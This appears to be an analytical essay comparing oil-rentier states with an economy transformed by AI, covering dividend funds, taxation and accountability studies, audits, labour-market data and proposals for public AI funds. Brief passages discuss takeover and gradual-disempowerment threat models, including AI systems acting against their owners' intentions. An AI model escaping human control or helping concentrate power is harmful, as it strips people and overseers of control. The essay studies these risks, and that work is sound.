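In 1999, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, the state asked Alaskans whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to cover it, and 83% voted no. For nearly two more decades, legislators used those earnings almost entirely to pay the dividend or kept them in the fund.

Alaska's other savings did not last as well. After the oil price collapsed in 2014, the state spent more than $10 billion from its budget reserves, which paid no dividend, before it turned to the Permanent Fund. This fits the idea that a dividend protects a fund, but the reserves also existed to cover such shortfalls, and the constitution protects the Permanent Fund's principal.

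The dividend lost its protection once the reserves ran low. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it in 2016, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators did not have to follow the old formula. Since 2017 they have set the amount in budget negotiations, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). A 2018 law limits withdrawals to about 5% of the fund's average value but does not set the split between dividends and public services.

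That question now dominates the state's politics. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, and the $3.8 billion the fund sent to the state in its latest financial year was about two-thirds of the revenue legislators could spend freely. The 2025 dividend of $1,000 was expected to cost $685 million. Only the education and health departments cost more, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that it was the smallest dividend in the state's history after inflation. Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed about $3,900, which would have cost roughly $2.7 billion and left little of the fund's money for anything else.

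Schools also compete for new oil money. *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus* (Smith, 2026) puts Alaska's windfall from that year's higher oil prices at nearly $600 million.

Cutting the dividend is hardest on the poor. A $1,000 cut is 5% of income for someone who earns $20,000, but only 0.5% for someone who earns $200,000. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, therefore argues against cutting dividends to pay for government. But large dividends also suit politicians who want votes. The Juneau Empire reports that since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. The pattern held in 2026, but only because of the $200 for energy.

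This can get much worse when politicians promise dividends before the money exists, as they did in Mongolia. In the 2008 election campaign, one of the two main parties offered every citizen 1 million tögrög from the country's mineral wealth, and the other offered 1.5 million. The government began monthly payments in 2010, before its largest new copper mine had produced anything, and had to borrow against future mining income to keep them going. It ended the universal payments in 2012.

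Alaska built up its fund for five years before it paid any dividends, and legal limits on withdrawals were already in place. There are too few cases to tell how much of the fund's survival is due to the dividend and how much to those limits. Alaskans have also defended their payments more consistently than the public services that compete with them for money.

### Paying oil money out and taxing it back

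Some economists want to give citizens a stake in the whole budget instead of in a single fund. In 2003 Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian proposed that Nigeria pay its oil revenue directly to its people, because the government had wasted so much of it. Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, later promoted a version called "oil to cash", in which the government would pay everyone an equal dividend and tax it like other income.

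Suppose a country of 20 million people earns $10 billion a year from oil. It pays each person $500 and takes back 40%, or $200, in tax. The government then has $4 billion to spend instead of $10 billion. If ministers want more, they have to ask for a tax increase that every household will notice.

Rulers who profit from controlling oil money have little reason to agree to this. A government also needs a reliable list of citizens, or officials will invent names and collect the payments themselves. And a poor country may need some of the other $6 billion for roads and power stations, which households cannot build themselves. Iran tried something similar in 2010, when it raised fuel prices and sent households monthly cash. But it did not tax the payments, and inflation soon wiped out most of their value.

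The tax is meant to make people more watchful, but if the state deducts it before they receive the money, they may not feel that they have lost anything.

### Whether taxpayers watch more closely

Political scientists have long argued that people who pay taxes demand more from their government. One reason may be that people mind losing a dollar they have earned more than missing out on a dollar they never had. Another is that taxpayers have a better idea of how much the government collects. Comparing countries cannot settle whether this is true, because people may also be more willing to pay taxes to a government that already serves them well.

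*Tax Me, But Spend Wisely?* (Gadenne, 2016) compared extra taxes with extra grants in Brazilian towns. From 1998, Brazil's development bank offered towns cheap loans to update their property registers, cross-check records and make taxes easier to pay. Mayors chose when to apply, but then waited up to four years for the money because the banks had a backlog. Tax revenue rose only once the programme started, not when mayors applied, which suggests that the programme caused the rise rather than the mayors' ambition.

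The 339 towns that joined collected 10 to 11 reais more per resident each year, an increase of about 10%. For every extra 10 reais, they had 4% to 5% more classrooms for their school-age children, and the schools were better equipped. Gadenne then studied towns that crossed one of the population thresholds for federal grants and so received 12 to 14 reais more per resident. Mayors can spend these grants as freely as local taxes, but the extra money had no detectable effect on classrooms or equipment.

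The towns that joined the tax programme were larger and richer than most, which could explain some of the contrast. When Gadenne compared more similar towns, the estimates changed little, but the difference between taxes and grants was no longer always statistically significant. Neither tax revenue nor grants clearly improved local health facilities.

Litschig and Morrison found that grants under the same rules did improve schooling in the 1980s. Gadenne points out that those grants were much larger, at 2.5% of local output in rural areas compared with less than 0.3% in the later period. Literacy was also lower in the 1980s, which left more room for improvement.

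Voters may have known more about the taxes than about the grants. In towns with a local radio station, mayors spent the two more similarly, which fits this explanation. But the programme also brought in new taxpayers, who were probably better off than other residents, and mayors may have built the schools these people wanted.

*How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler 2012) tested how citizens react to windfalls and taxes in Blora, an Indonesian district that gets most of its revenue from central government transfers and expects oil and gas money. Canvassers visited 1,863 randomly chosen adults in 93 villages. Some received 10,000 rupiah, about a dollar, for their time and learned that most of the district's revenue came from transfers, oil and gas. Others received 14,000 rupiah but had to hand back 4,000 as a simulated tax, so both groups kept the same amount.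 The taxed group learned that taxes were an important part of the district's revenue.

In the tax group, 81% wanted to learn more about how the district spent its budget, compared with 76% in the windfall group. Everyone also received a postcard to tell the government that they were satisfied or that it should do better. To send it, they had to walk about ten minutes to a special mailbox. Nearly four-fifths of each group sent the card, and the tax had no clear effect on that share.

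Half of the participants in each group also learned how the district spent its money, including that only about 30% went on programmes and services for citizens. Among those who did not learn this, the share sending critical postcards, minus the share sending satisfied ones, was 6 percentage points higher in the tax group. Among those who did, the two groups were about equally critical. Telling people how the government spends its money may therefore have some of the same effect as taxing them.

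The experiment somewhat resembles a small trial of paying out oil money and taxing it back, since people gave up part of a sum they had just received. This made them more curious about the budget but no more likely to act. A real tax might have a stronger effect because people pay it every year, or a weaker one because they get used to it. The results seem fairly reliable. Other researchers reran the analysis in 2022 and reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications.

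Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a tax in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where most people had never had to pay one. The provincial government ran a property tax campaign in a random selection of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. The share of residents who attended a town hall meeting or submitted an evaluation of the government rose from roughly 16% to 21%.

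Congo had postponed its elections indefinitely, so Weigel worked with the government to create these ways of taking part, according to a World Bank blog post. Weigel estimates that taking part cost the average citizen about a day's household income.

People in the taxed neighbourhoods also came to think that the government had more revenue, lost less of it to theft and had a greater duty to provide services. A 2019 draft of the study, Weigel's *Building State and Citizen*, argues that the campaign made the state look more capable, so residents saw more point in making demands. If so, they were responding to the state's effort to tax them as much as to losing money.

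ICTD, a research centre on taxation, points out that men made up 75% of those at the meetings. It also warns that taxes hidden in the price of goods may do less to make people speak up. The study measured whether residents spoke up, but not whether the government then served them better.

Taxes therefore seem to make people somewhat more attentive if they notice the tax and have some way to complain. An oil state that quietly deducted tax from a dividend and held no real elections would probably not make its citizens much more attentive.

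### Audits before and after elections

A lottery decided when auditors visited each Brazilian town, so researchers could also test how voters react to the findings. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan estimated, in early work that Gadenne cites, that 8% of the audited money had gone astray.

In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan studied 373 towns where the mayor could run again in October 2004. The lottery had sent auditors to 205 of them before the election and to the rest afterwards. Among mayors whose audits found two corrupt acts, publishing the report before the election lowered the chance of winning by about 7 percentage points, and by about 11 points in towns with a local radio station. Honest mayors did better if voters heard about a clean report on the radio.

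Brollo and colleagues later found that voters punished corruption less in towns with larger budgets, so audits may work least well where a windfall makes them most necessary. Voters also need a better candidate to turn to. In Mexico, Alberto Chong and colleagues found that leaflets about severe corruption reduced votes for challengers as well as incumbents, because many disgusted people stayed at home. Thad Dunning and colleagues (2019) combined the results of coordinated experiments in several countries and found that typical voter information campaigns had no overall effect on how people voted. Brazil's official audits may have been more credible than a leaflet, and radio stations repeated the findings to whole towns.

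Audits may reduce corruption mainly through fear of punishment outside elections. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), by Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan, compared towns that had been randomly selected for an earlier audit with towns being audited for the first time. The earlier audit reduced later corruption by about 8% and made legal action, such as a police operation or a mayor's conviction, about 20% more likely. The researchers used a model to separate the possible causes and attributed most of the reduction to fear of non-electoral punishment, above all in court. The 8% drop is modest, and it refers to the number of violations, not the amount of money stolen.

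Benjamin Olken (2007) compared official audits with monitoring by citizens in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. To measure theft, he had engineers dig up samples of each road and estimate what it should have cost. Missing spending fell by 8 percentage points when villages knew that an audit was certain rather than 4% likely. Inviting more villagers to meetings about the project had little effect on average. An individual villager gains little from checking the price of gravel, which auditors are paid to do.

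Auditors still depend on the courts. In Blora, a court convicted the former chairman of the district legislature and three deputies over about $721,000 missing from the 2004 budget. Just before candidates had to register for the 2010 election, the Supreme Court overturned the chairman's conviction but not the deputies', and he then ran for district head.

### Publishing what oil companies pay

Britain launched the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) in 2002 to help citizens of resource-rich countries trace their governments' income, and more than 50 countries have since joined. Oil and mining companies report what they pay the government, the government reports what it receives, and an independent firm compares the two. If companies report $2 billion and the treasury reports $1.8 billion, someone has to explain the missing $200 million. Officials, companies and civil society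 groups oversee the process together.

The original rules covered only money paid into the treasury, so a minister could report all of it and still steal it later. Later versions added contracts, licences, the dealings of state oil companies and who really owned the companies involved. Nigeria's reports have shown that the state oil company and private firms owed the treasury billions of dollars, but the government has recovered only part of it.

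Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues (2016) studied the first 16 countries to meet the EITI's requirements. On most measures of government and development, these countries did no better after meeting the requirements than before, and no better than other countries. However, Elissaios Papyrakis and colleagues (2017) found that although corruption tended to get worse over time in mineral-rich countries, it did so less in those that had joined the EITI.

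Neither study can show what membership caused. Governments choose when to join, sometimes because they already want reform or want to please lenders. The studies also rely on ratings of how corrupt a country seems, and disclosure can worsen those ratings by exposing old thefts.

Figures about oil payments are useful only if journalists, campaigners or members of parliament can ask questions about them without going to prison. The EITI therefore requires governments to let civil society groups take part freely, but it can only suspend or expel those that refuse. In 2017 it suspended Azerbaijan for restricting such groups, and Azerbaijan left the next day. Within a year, European development banks had approved large loans for the pipeline to carry Azerbaijani gas to Europe.

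## Whether AI income would work like oil income

The safeguards built for oil money work best when a government still needs its people for something, such as taxes, votes or soldiers. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine argue that AI could remove most of that need. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do most paid work better and more cheaply than people.
2. The income from that work goes mainly to a few AI companies, the states that tax them and the owners of what AI runs on, such as chips and energy.
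3. Governments and companies no longer depend on ordinary people for revenue.
4. They therefore invest less in people, for example in schools, wages and welfare.

Oil states are the main precedent. A ruler who can sell oil gains little by educating people so that the state can later tax their earnings. Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after ordinary people both because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power. AI would remove the financial reason directly and, they fear, weaken the political one.

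They see two ways out. A country can have institutions strong enough to share the income, as Norway had before it found oil, or it can build industries that need many workers. They do not count Oman's path as a third, because a ruler who shares money under threat of rebellion can later return to repression.

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, ministries and army, whereas AI and robots could eventually do all of that work. Oil also runs out or loses its market, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, but AI keeps improving and so gives them no such reason.

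The model by Mehlum and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose 100 business people each earn $10,000 from production, and there is also a rent of $1 million to be divided. Production holds up only if a producer gets at least half as much of the rent as someone who gives up work to grab it. If AI undercuts the producers so that each can earn only $1,000, the required ratio rises to $1 million/($1 million + 100 × $1,000), or 91%. Institutions would have to be nearly perfect, because people would lose so little by giving up work to fight over the rent. The model was not designed for AI, but it shows why a windfall that also destroys other income is harder to manage.

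The evidence from oil states is weaker than Drago and Laine suggest. Havranek and colleagues found little sign of an average effect on growth, and the political harm seems to fall mainly on countries that were already autocratic.

### Whether AI is replacing workers

Drago and Laine predicted in April 2025 that companies would first stop hiring juniors and only later fire people, a process they call "pyramid replacement". They imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year. Most firms would hesitate to fire people over it, but they would recruit fewer graduates. As the systems improved, the same thing would happen to more senior jobs.

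American data from late 2026 resemble the start of this process. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The report found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, a gap of about 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think employers are mostly hiring less rather than laying people off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

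Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree could also explain part of the gap, as the researchers acknowledge. Comparing graduates from the same year gives better evidence because they all face the same interest rates. The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that the job market is as hard as in a major recession for some graduates, especially in computer science. AI may not be the only reason, because technology companies also hired unusually many people during the pandemic.

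The labour market as a whole does not look like one in which machines have replaced most people. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But unemployment was only 4.0%. Rainey explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) that it fell because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Some of them may have given up looking for work. Net immigration is also close to zero, so even slow job growth is enough to keep unemployment from rising, the economist Dean Baker says in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Rainey also credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs that month.

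*Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), estimates that the United States could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, continuing the pattern of earlier technologies. About 11 million workers (range 6 million to 16 million) might have to change occupation, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. The adjustment would be painful, but the government would still rely on taxes from workers.

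Healthy employment today does not rule out a collapse later. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks of equal length and AI takes over nine of them. A worker who spends all day on the tenth can finish ten times as much and may become more valuable. Once AI can also do the tenth task for $10,000 a year, few employers will pay a person more than that to do it. In simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. In another scenario they simulate, there are always some tasks that AI cannot do, and wages eventually recover. We cannot yet tell from the evidence which path the economy is on.

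### Who would collect the income

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public AI models, and few other companies can afford to compete with them. But customers have cheaper alternatives soon after each advance. The research group Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling fast. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind the strongest models.

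This is a serious problem for the comparison with oil. The owner of an oil field can live off it for decades, but an AI company that stopped developing new models would soon be selling something customers could get elsewhere for very little. Suppose a model brings in $10 billion a year. If its price fell by 90% and customers bought no more than before, it would bring in $1 billion the next year. The company has to keep paying for better models to stay in business, and the income it needs for this is not rent.

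Falling prices do not prove that profits are disappearing. The cost of running a model may fall just as fast as its price, and customers may buy far more when it is cheap. A model a few months ahead of its rivals may also be worth a great deal to a bank, an army or an AI company that uses it to design the next one.

Competition between AI companies may also just move the rent to the owners of things they all need. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips for advanced AI, kept about 75% of its revenue in the year to January 2025 after paying the direct costs of its products. Competition from other chip makers may eventually reduce that margin, but the supply of land is hard to increase. Drago and Laine expect landlords and energy companies to do well. They cite the economist Matthew Barnett, who argues that when labour becomes abundant, land and other things in fixed supply can take a growing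 share of income. In farming societies, for example, labourers often earned barely enough to live on.

If AI replaced most labour, someone who owns no shares or land would lose their wages whether the rent went to an AI company, a chip designer or a landlord. Competition would help by making many goods cheaper, but it could also leave the government with less money to share, since companies with thin profits pay little profit tax. The intelligence curse therefore depends less on a lasting AI monopoly than on whether people can still earn a living from their work.

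### Why governments might still look after people

The rich countries of the OECD already spend an average of about 8% of GDP on public pensions, although most pensioners will never earn a wage again. Pensioners vote, as do their children, and most workers expect to need a pension themselves. If AI replaced most workers, most voters would need support.

Voting protects some groups better than others. In 2021 the United States temporarily increased payments to families with children, and the child poverty rate fell to 5.2% on a measure that counts such aid. Congress let the increase and other pandemic support lapse, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022.

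AI might also make votes count for less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which elections continue but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Voters could struggle to understand or challenge the result. Welfare could make this worse, because a government can cut off the whole income of a critic who lives on state payments but can do only limited harm to one who earns a wage from a private employer. Kulveit and colleagues therefore warn that redistribution would solve an economic problem by making people depend more on the state's good behaviour.

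Where people can't vote a government out, the threat of revolt may still protect them. That threat led Oman's rulers to build schools and clinics. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government that recruits its soldiers and police from ordinary people cannot treat those people too badly. With enough AI, a ruler might detect a protest before it starts and suppress it with machines, which have no ties to the protesters. Drago and Laine think autocracies would succumb to the intelligence curse for this reason.

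However, *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Laws usually work by threatening punishment, which may not deter an AI agent, and AI agents lack the loyalty that a regime tries to instil in its citizens. Foreign governments or rebels could also use AI to attack a regime's computer systems, while more citizens could be left without work or a reason to support the regime. Which argument is right depends mostly on whether rulers can control their own AI systems better than their enemies can disrupt them. There is little evidence on that yet, and a regime could be both insecure and brutal.

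Some people in power would want to help others even if they gained nothing. AI could make this much cheaper. If output per person rose tenfold, a government could give everyone today's average income with a tenth of what the economy produced. Much of what people need for a decent life might also become cheaper, although housing could cost more if data centres competed with people for land and energy.

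Drago and Laine reply that neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural limit. Countries that spend less on people might outcompete more generous ones. Suppose two economies start out the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 20% a year, while the other spends a tenth of its output on its people and grows by 18%. After 20 years the first is 40% larger. A lead of that size could matter in a war, but many countries survive next to much larger neighbours, and alliances or treaties can protect them.

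Drago and Laine cite research by McInnes and colleagues on ancient weapons to show that such pressures can shape societies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite held power. Iron was common enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth then spread more widely. AI could reverse that change by letting a few people field an army without recruits. This account is plausible, but much else changed between the Bronze Age and the Iron Age, so it is weak evidence of how quickly or strongly AI would change politics.

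Drago and Laine also consider two ways AI might end competition between states. One country or company could take over the world, but nobody could then correct it if it turned out to be corrupt. AI could instead help governments reach agreements that hold, but Drago and Laine doubt this would happen before AI replaced most workers.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

Kulveit and colleagues also use rentier states as an example, but their concern is broader. In the intelligence curse, companies and governments benefit while ordinary people lose, whereas in gradual disempowerment even the winners might eventually lose control, because each has a reason to hand decisions to AI. A company that requires human approval for every purchase may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind a rival that lets AI run its defences. This could happen without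 anyone planning it, even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because these systems needed people to function. A firm needs workers and customers, an ideology needs believers, and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill all these roles, AI systems could keep spreading an ideology even while it ruined the people who believed in it. Drago and Laine say much less about culture.

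Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. People might live comfortably but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they could no longer afford basic necessities, even though total output was growing.

People would probably notice such changes and resist. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies made rich by AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that their account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. A wave of layoffs could also produce strikes, new political parties or bans on some uses of AI. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI might cause major conflict before it arrives.

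That criticism makes it less likely that people would lose power without resisting, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. A backlash is most likely to work while governments and companies still need workers, because strikes have little effect when employers can easily replace the strikers. For a similar reason, *Position* (2026) argues for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so.

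### How AI differs from oil

Oil lies in one place, so the government that controls the land can tax it or take it over. A company can copy an AI model to another country in minutes and book its profits wherever taxes are low. Data centres are harder to move, but a company can build the next one elsewhere. Governments may therefore find it harder to collect AI rents than oil rents.

This also means that most countries might lose jobs without receiving any of the rent. If a bank in Kenya replaced its clerks with an American company's model, Kenya would lose the clerks' income tax, while other countries would collect most of the tax on the AI company's profits. Such a country would be more like an oil importer than like Saudi Arabia. Its government would still need its people to work and pay taxes, but it would have less money to invest in them.

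In most oil states the government owns the oil, and the money reaches the ruler directly. Private companies own the leading AI models, so a government that wants a share of the income has to tax those companies. Their owners may insist on fair courts and limits on official power in return, as other taxpayers have done. But the owners would be bargaining for themselves, and a state that depended on five companies might listen only to them.

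An oil field produces less as it empties, and many countries became more democratic after their oil production peaked. AI has no equivalent peak, so citizens could not wait for the money to run out. But AI models lose value quickly and chips wear out, so AI income depends on constant new investment. If an incompetent ruler seized an AI company, its engineers could leave and its models could be out of date within a year or two. A ruler can damage an oil industry in the same way, as happened in Venezuela, but the oil stays in the ground.

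AI differs from oil most dangerously in two ways that have little to do with income. AI could supply force directly, whereas oil money can only pay for it. AI systems can also act in ways their owners did not intend, so a government might receive an AI windfall without fully controlling it. Studies of oil states offer almost no guidance on that problem.

### What government revenue shows

According to Drago and Laine, a sign that the intelligence curse has begun would be that the revenue of rich countries starts to look like that of resource states. They report that Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. In 2022, taxes on company profits supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country.

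The OECD's figures for 2023 show little change. Company taxes supplied about 12% of tax revenue on average. About half came from personal income tax and social security contributions, which mostly depend on wages, and roughly 30% came from taxes on goods and services, which people largely pay out of wages and pensions. For the company share to reach Norway's 30% with total revenue unchanged, companies would have to pay two and a half times as much as they do now. If the whole increase went to cutting taxes on work, those taxes would fall by more than a third.

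This measure can give a false alarm. Ireland gets more than a quarter of its tax revenue from company profits, much of it from a few American technology and drug companies, yet it remains a democracy that spends heavily on schools and health care. Its government has set up savings funds because it worries about what would happen if those companies left.

The warning could also come too late. Companies that build data centres can deduct much of the cost from their taxable profits, so an AI boom may at first reduce the tax they pay. In the United States, federal corporate tax revenue fell from about $530 billion in 2024 to about $450 billion in 2025, partly because a new law allowed larger deductions for investment. A government that expected to need its people less could also begin to neglect them well before its revenue changed.

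Kulveit and colleagues would therefore track other figures, such as the share of GDP that AI produces and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. They also suggest watching the share of GDP that goes to workers, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. A lasting fall would be a more direct sign that people were losing their economic importance, although it could also have other causes, such as weaker trade unions.

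Even a very large AI industry would not by itself turn the United States into a rentier state. In Amodei's example, AI companies and their suppliers bring in $3 trillion a year. If all of that were profit, which is far too generous an assumption, the 21% federal tax on company profits would raise $630 billion. Adding this to 2025 revenue would bring company taxes to about 18% of the federal total. The government would depend mainly on AI for its income only if wages, and the taxes on them, also collapsed.

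## Proposals to share the wealth from AI

Taxes on company profits could replace only a small part of the wages people might lose to AI. Several proposals would therefore give the public a larger claim on AI companies or on the use of AI.

| Proposal | Who pays | When | Who controls the money | Who receives it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (2020) | AI companies that sign it | Only if their profits become enormous | Not settled | People worldwide | No leading company has publicly signed |
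| OpenAI's public wealth fund and the 5% stakes (2026) | AI companies, in shares | Once they reach a deal | Not settled | American citizens | Early talks, no deal announced |
| Sanders's bill (June 2026) | Owners of large AI companies, in shares | Within 90 days of the law or of a company qualifying | A seven-member commission | Americans, through payments and services | Introduced but not passed |
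| Amodei's taxes and income support (June 2026) | AI companies or investors | If AI permanently reduces the need for workers | The government | People who lose income | A proposal |
| Token tax | AI companies, which may raise prices | Whenever people use AI | The government where the user is | That country's budget | A research proposal |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | Seven co-founders | When they choose | The founders and the causes they fund | Causes they choose | Pledged, and the shares now trade publicly |

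### Promises made before the money arrives

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of any profits above a very high level, such as 1% of the world's economic output. That is now roughly $1.2 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned. If a company promised half of its profits above that level and then made $1.5 trillion, it would owe $150 billion. Signing costs a company little today because it will probably never have to pay.

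The high threshold is also a weakness. If AI took most people's jobs but several AI companies, a chip designer and many landlords shared the income from AI, perhaps none of them would earn enough to owe anything.

A company could also change its promise before the payment came due, as OpenAI did with a similar promise. In 2019 it limited its first outside investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares, which have no limit on returns, and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company, a stake that may prove very valuable.

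Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. Fortune reported in October that the pledged shares could be worth nearly $80 billion, or about $235 for each American if the founders divided the money equally in a one-time payment. They are free to choose other causes, and nobody else has a claim on the money. Fortune also reported that the company's share structure lets them give the shares away without losing control of Anthropic.

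### A public share of AI companies

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in the growth AI brings. By July it was discussing giving the US government 5% of the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would.

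Members of the Trump administration disagreed about who should get the shares. Semafor reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Trump Accounts would do little for older workers who lose their jobs to AI.

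Axios described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The government already holds stakes in other companies, including 9.9% of the chip maker Intel, whose shares had risen nearly 400% since the government invested. But Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, points out that income from such stakes has no defined purpose. No existing rule would direct income from AI shares to people who lose their jobs to AI.

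Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would make companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales give half of their shares to a public fund. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business, according to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The fund would spend 5% of its value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care, education and housing.

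*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million people, but paying that out would leave almost nothing for services. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, and $350 billion is only about 3% of that, so the fund could make up for a small loss of work but not for a collapse in wages.

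Even $350 billion a year would be hard to raise. The fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). If private owners kept the other half of the shares and received the same dividend, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. The companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

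Many AI companies do not make a profit. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to internal projections cited by Fortune (2026). If AI companies paid dividends worth 0.5% of their value, the fund could give each American only about $100 a year.

Fortune calls a public stake in companies with such losses a bailout. It would be one if the government bought new shares to keep the companies going, but under Sanders's bill the government would pay nothing for the shares and could not use the fund to rescue AI companies. A government that depended on their dividends might still be tempted to rescue them with other money.

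Sanders argues that the public deserves a share because AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of tens of millions of people. Schena reports that about seven in ten Americans in a June survey supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that he also wanted the public to own part of AI companies but could not support a 50% stake, according to Fortune (2026).

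The main economic objection is that investors might put less money into AI if they expected to lose half of it. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, points out that oil is a natural resource, whereas the value of AI depends on continued innovation by private companies. In theory, a one-time tax on existing shares does not discourage future investment, because nobody can avoid it. But Sanders's tax would also apply to new companies once they grew large enough. A company with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, but if it sold another $1 million, its owners could lose half of their shares. Some companies would probably stay small or move their work abroad, although the bill has rules against moving a company's headquarters to avoid the tax.

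Roll Call wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to introduce it again.

### Why AI shares are a risky form of insurance

Norway invests its oil income in thousands of companies abroad, so a fall in the oil price does not ruin its savings. Sanders's fund would hold shares only in AI companies, the industry whose effects it is supposed to cushion.

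Broad ownership of AI companies' shares could work well if those companies grew rich by replacing workers, because the shares would rise in value just when people needed the money. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood describe such ownership as insurance against uncertainty about how AI will develop. The insurance would fail if AI replaced workers but competition kept AI companies' profits low, or if landlords and energy companies took most of the income.

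It would also fail if the AI boom collapsed, because people who build data centres could lose their jobs at the same time as the fund lost value. Technology shares had a milder fall in the autumn of 2026. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to a December report by 24/7 Wall St. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported.

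If Sanders's fund lost a quarter of its value, it would shrink from $7 trillion to $5.25 trillion, and the yearly payment would eventually fall from about $1,000 to about $770. The bill would slow the decline by basing payments on the shares' average value over time. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but households that relied on the payments would still lose income.

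A fund could reduce this risk by gradually selling AI shares and buying a broader mix of investments. If it replaced 5% of its remaining AI shares each year, it would have replaced about half after 14 years. But Sanders also wants the fund to influence AI companies. It would lose votes with every share it sold, so the bill gives up safer savings for more control.

### When the government owns what it regulates

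A government that owns part of an AI company loses money if its rules make the company less valuable. Suppose the government delays a new model for safety reasons, and the company's value falls from $1 trillion to $900 billion. A government with 5% of the shares would lose $5 billion, and one with half would lose $50 billion.

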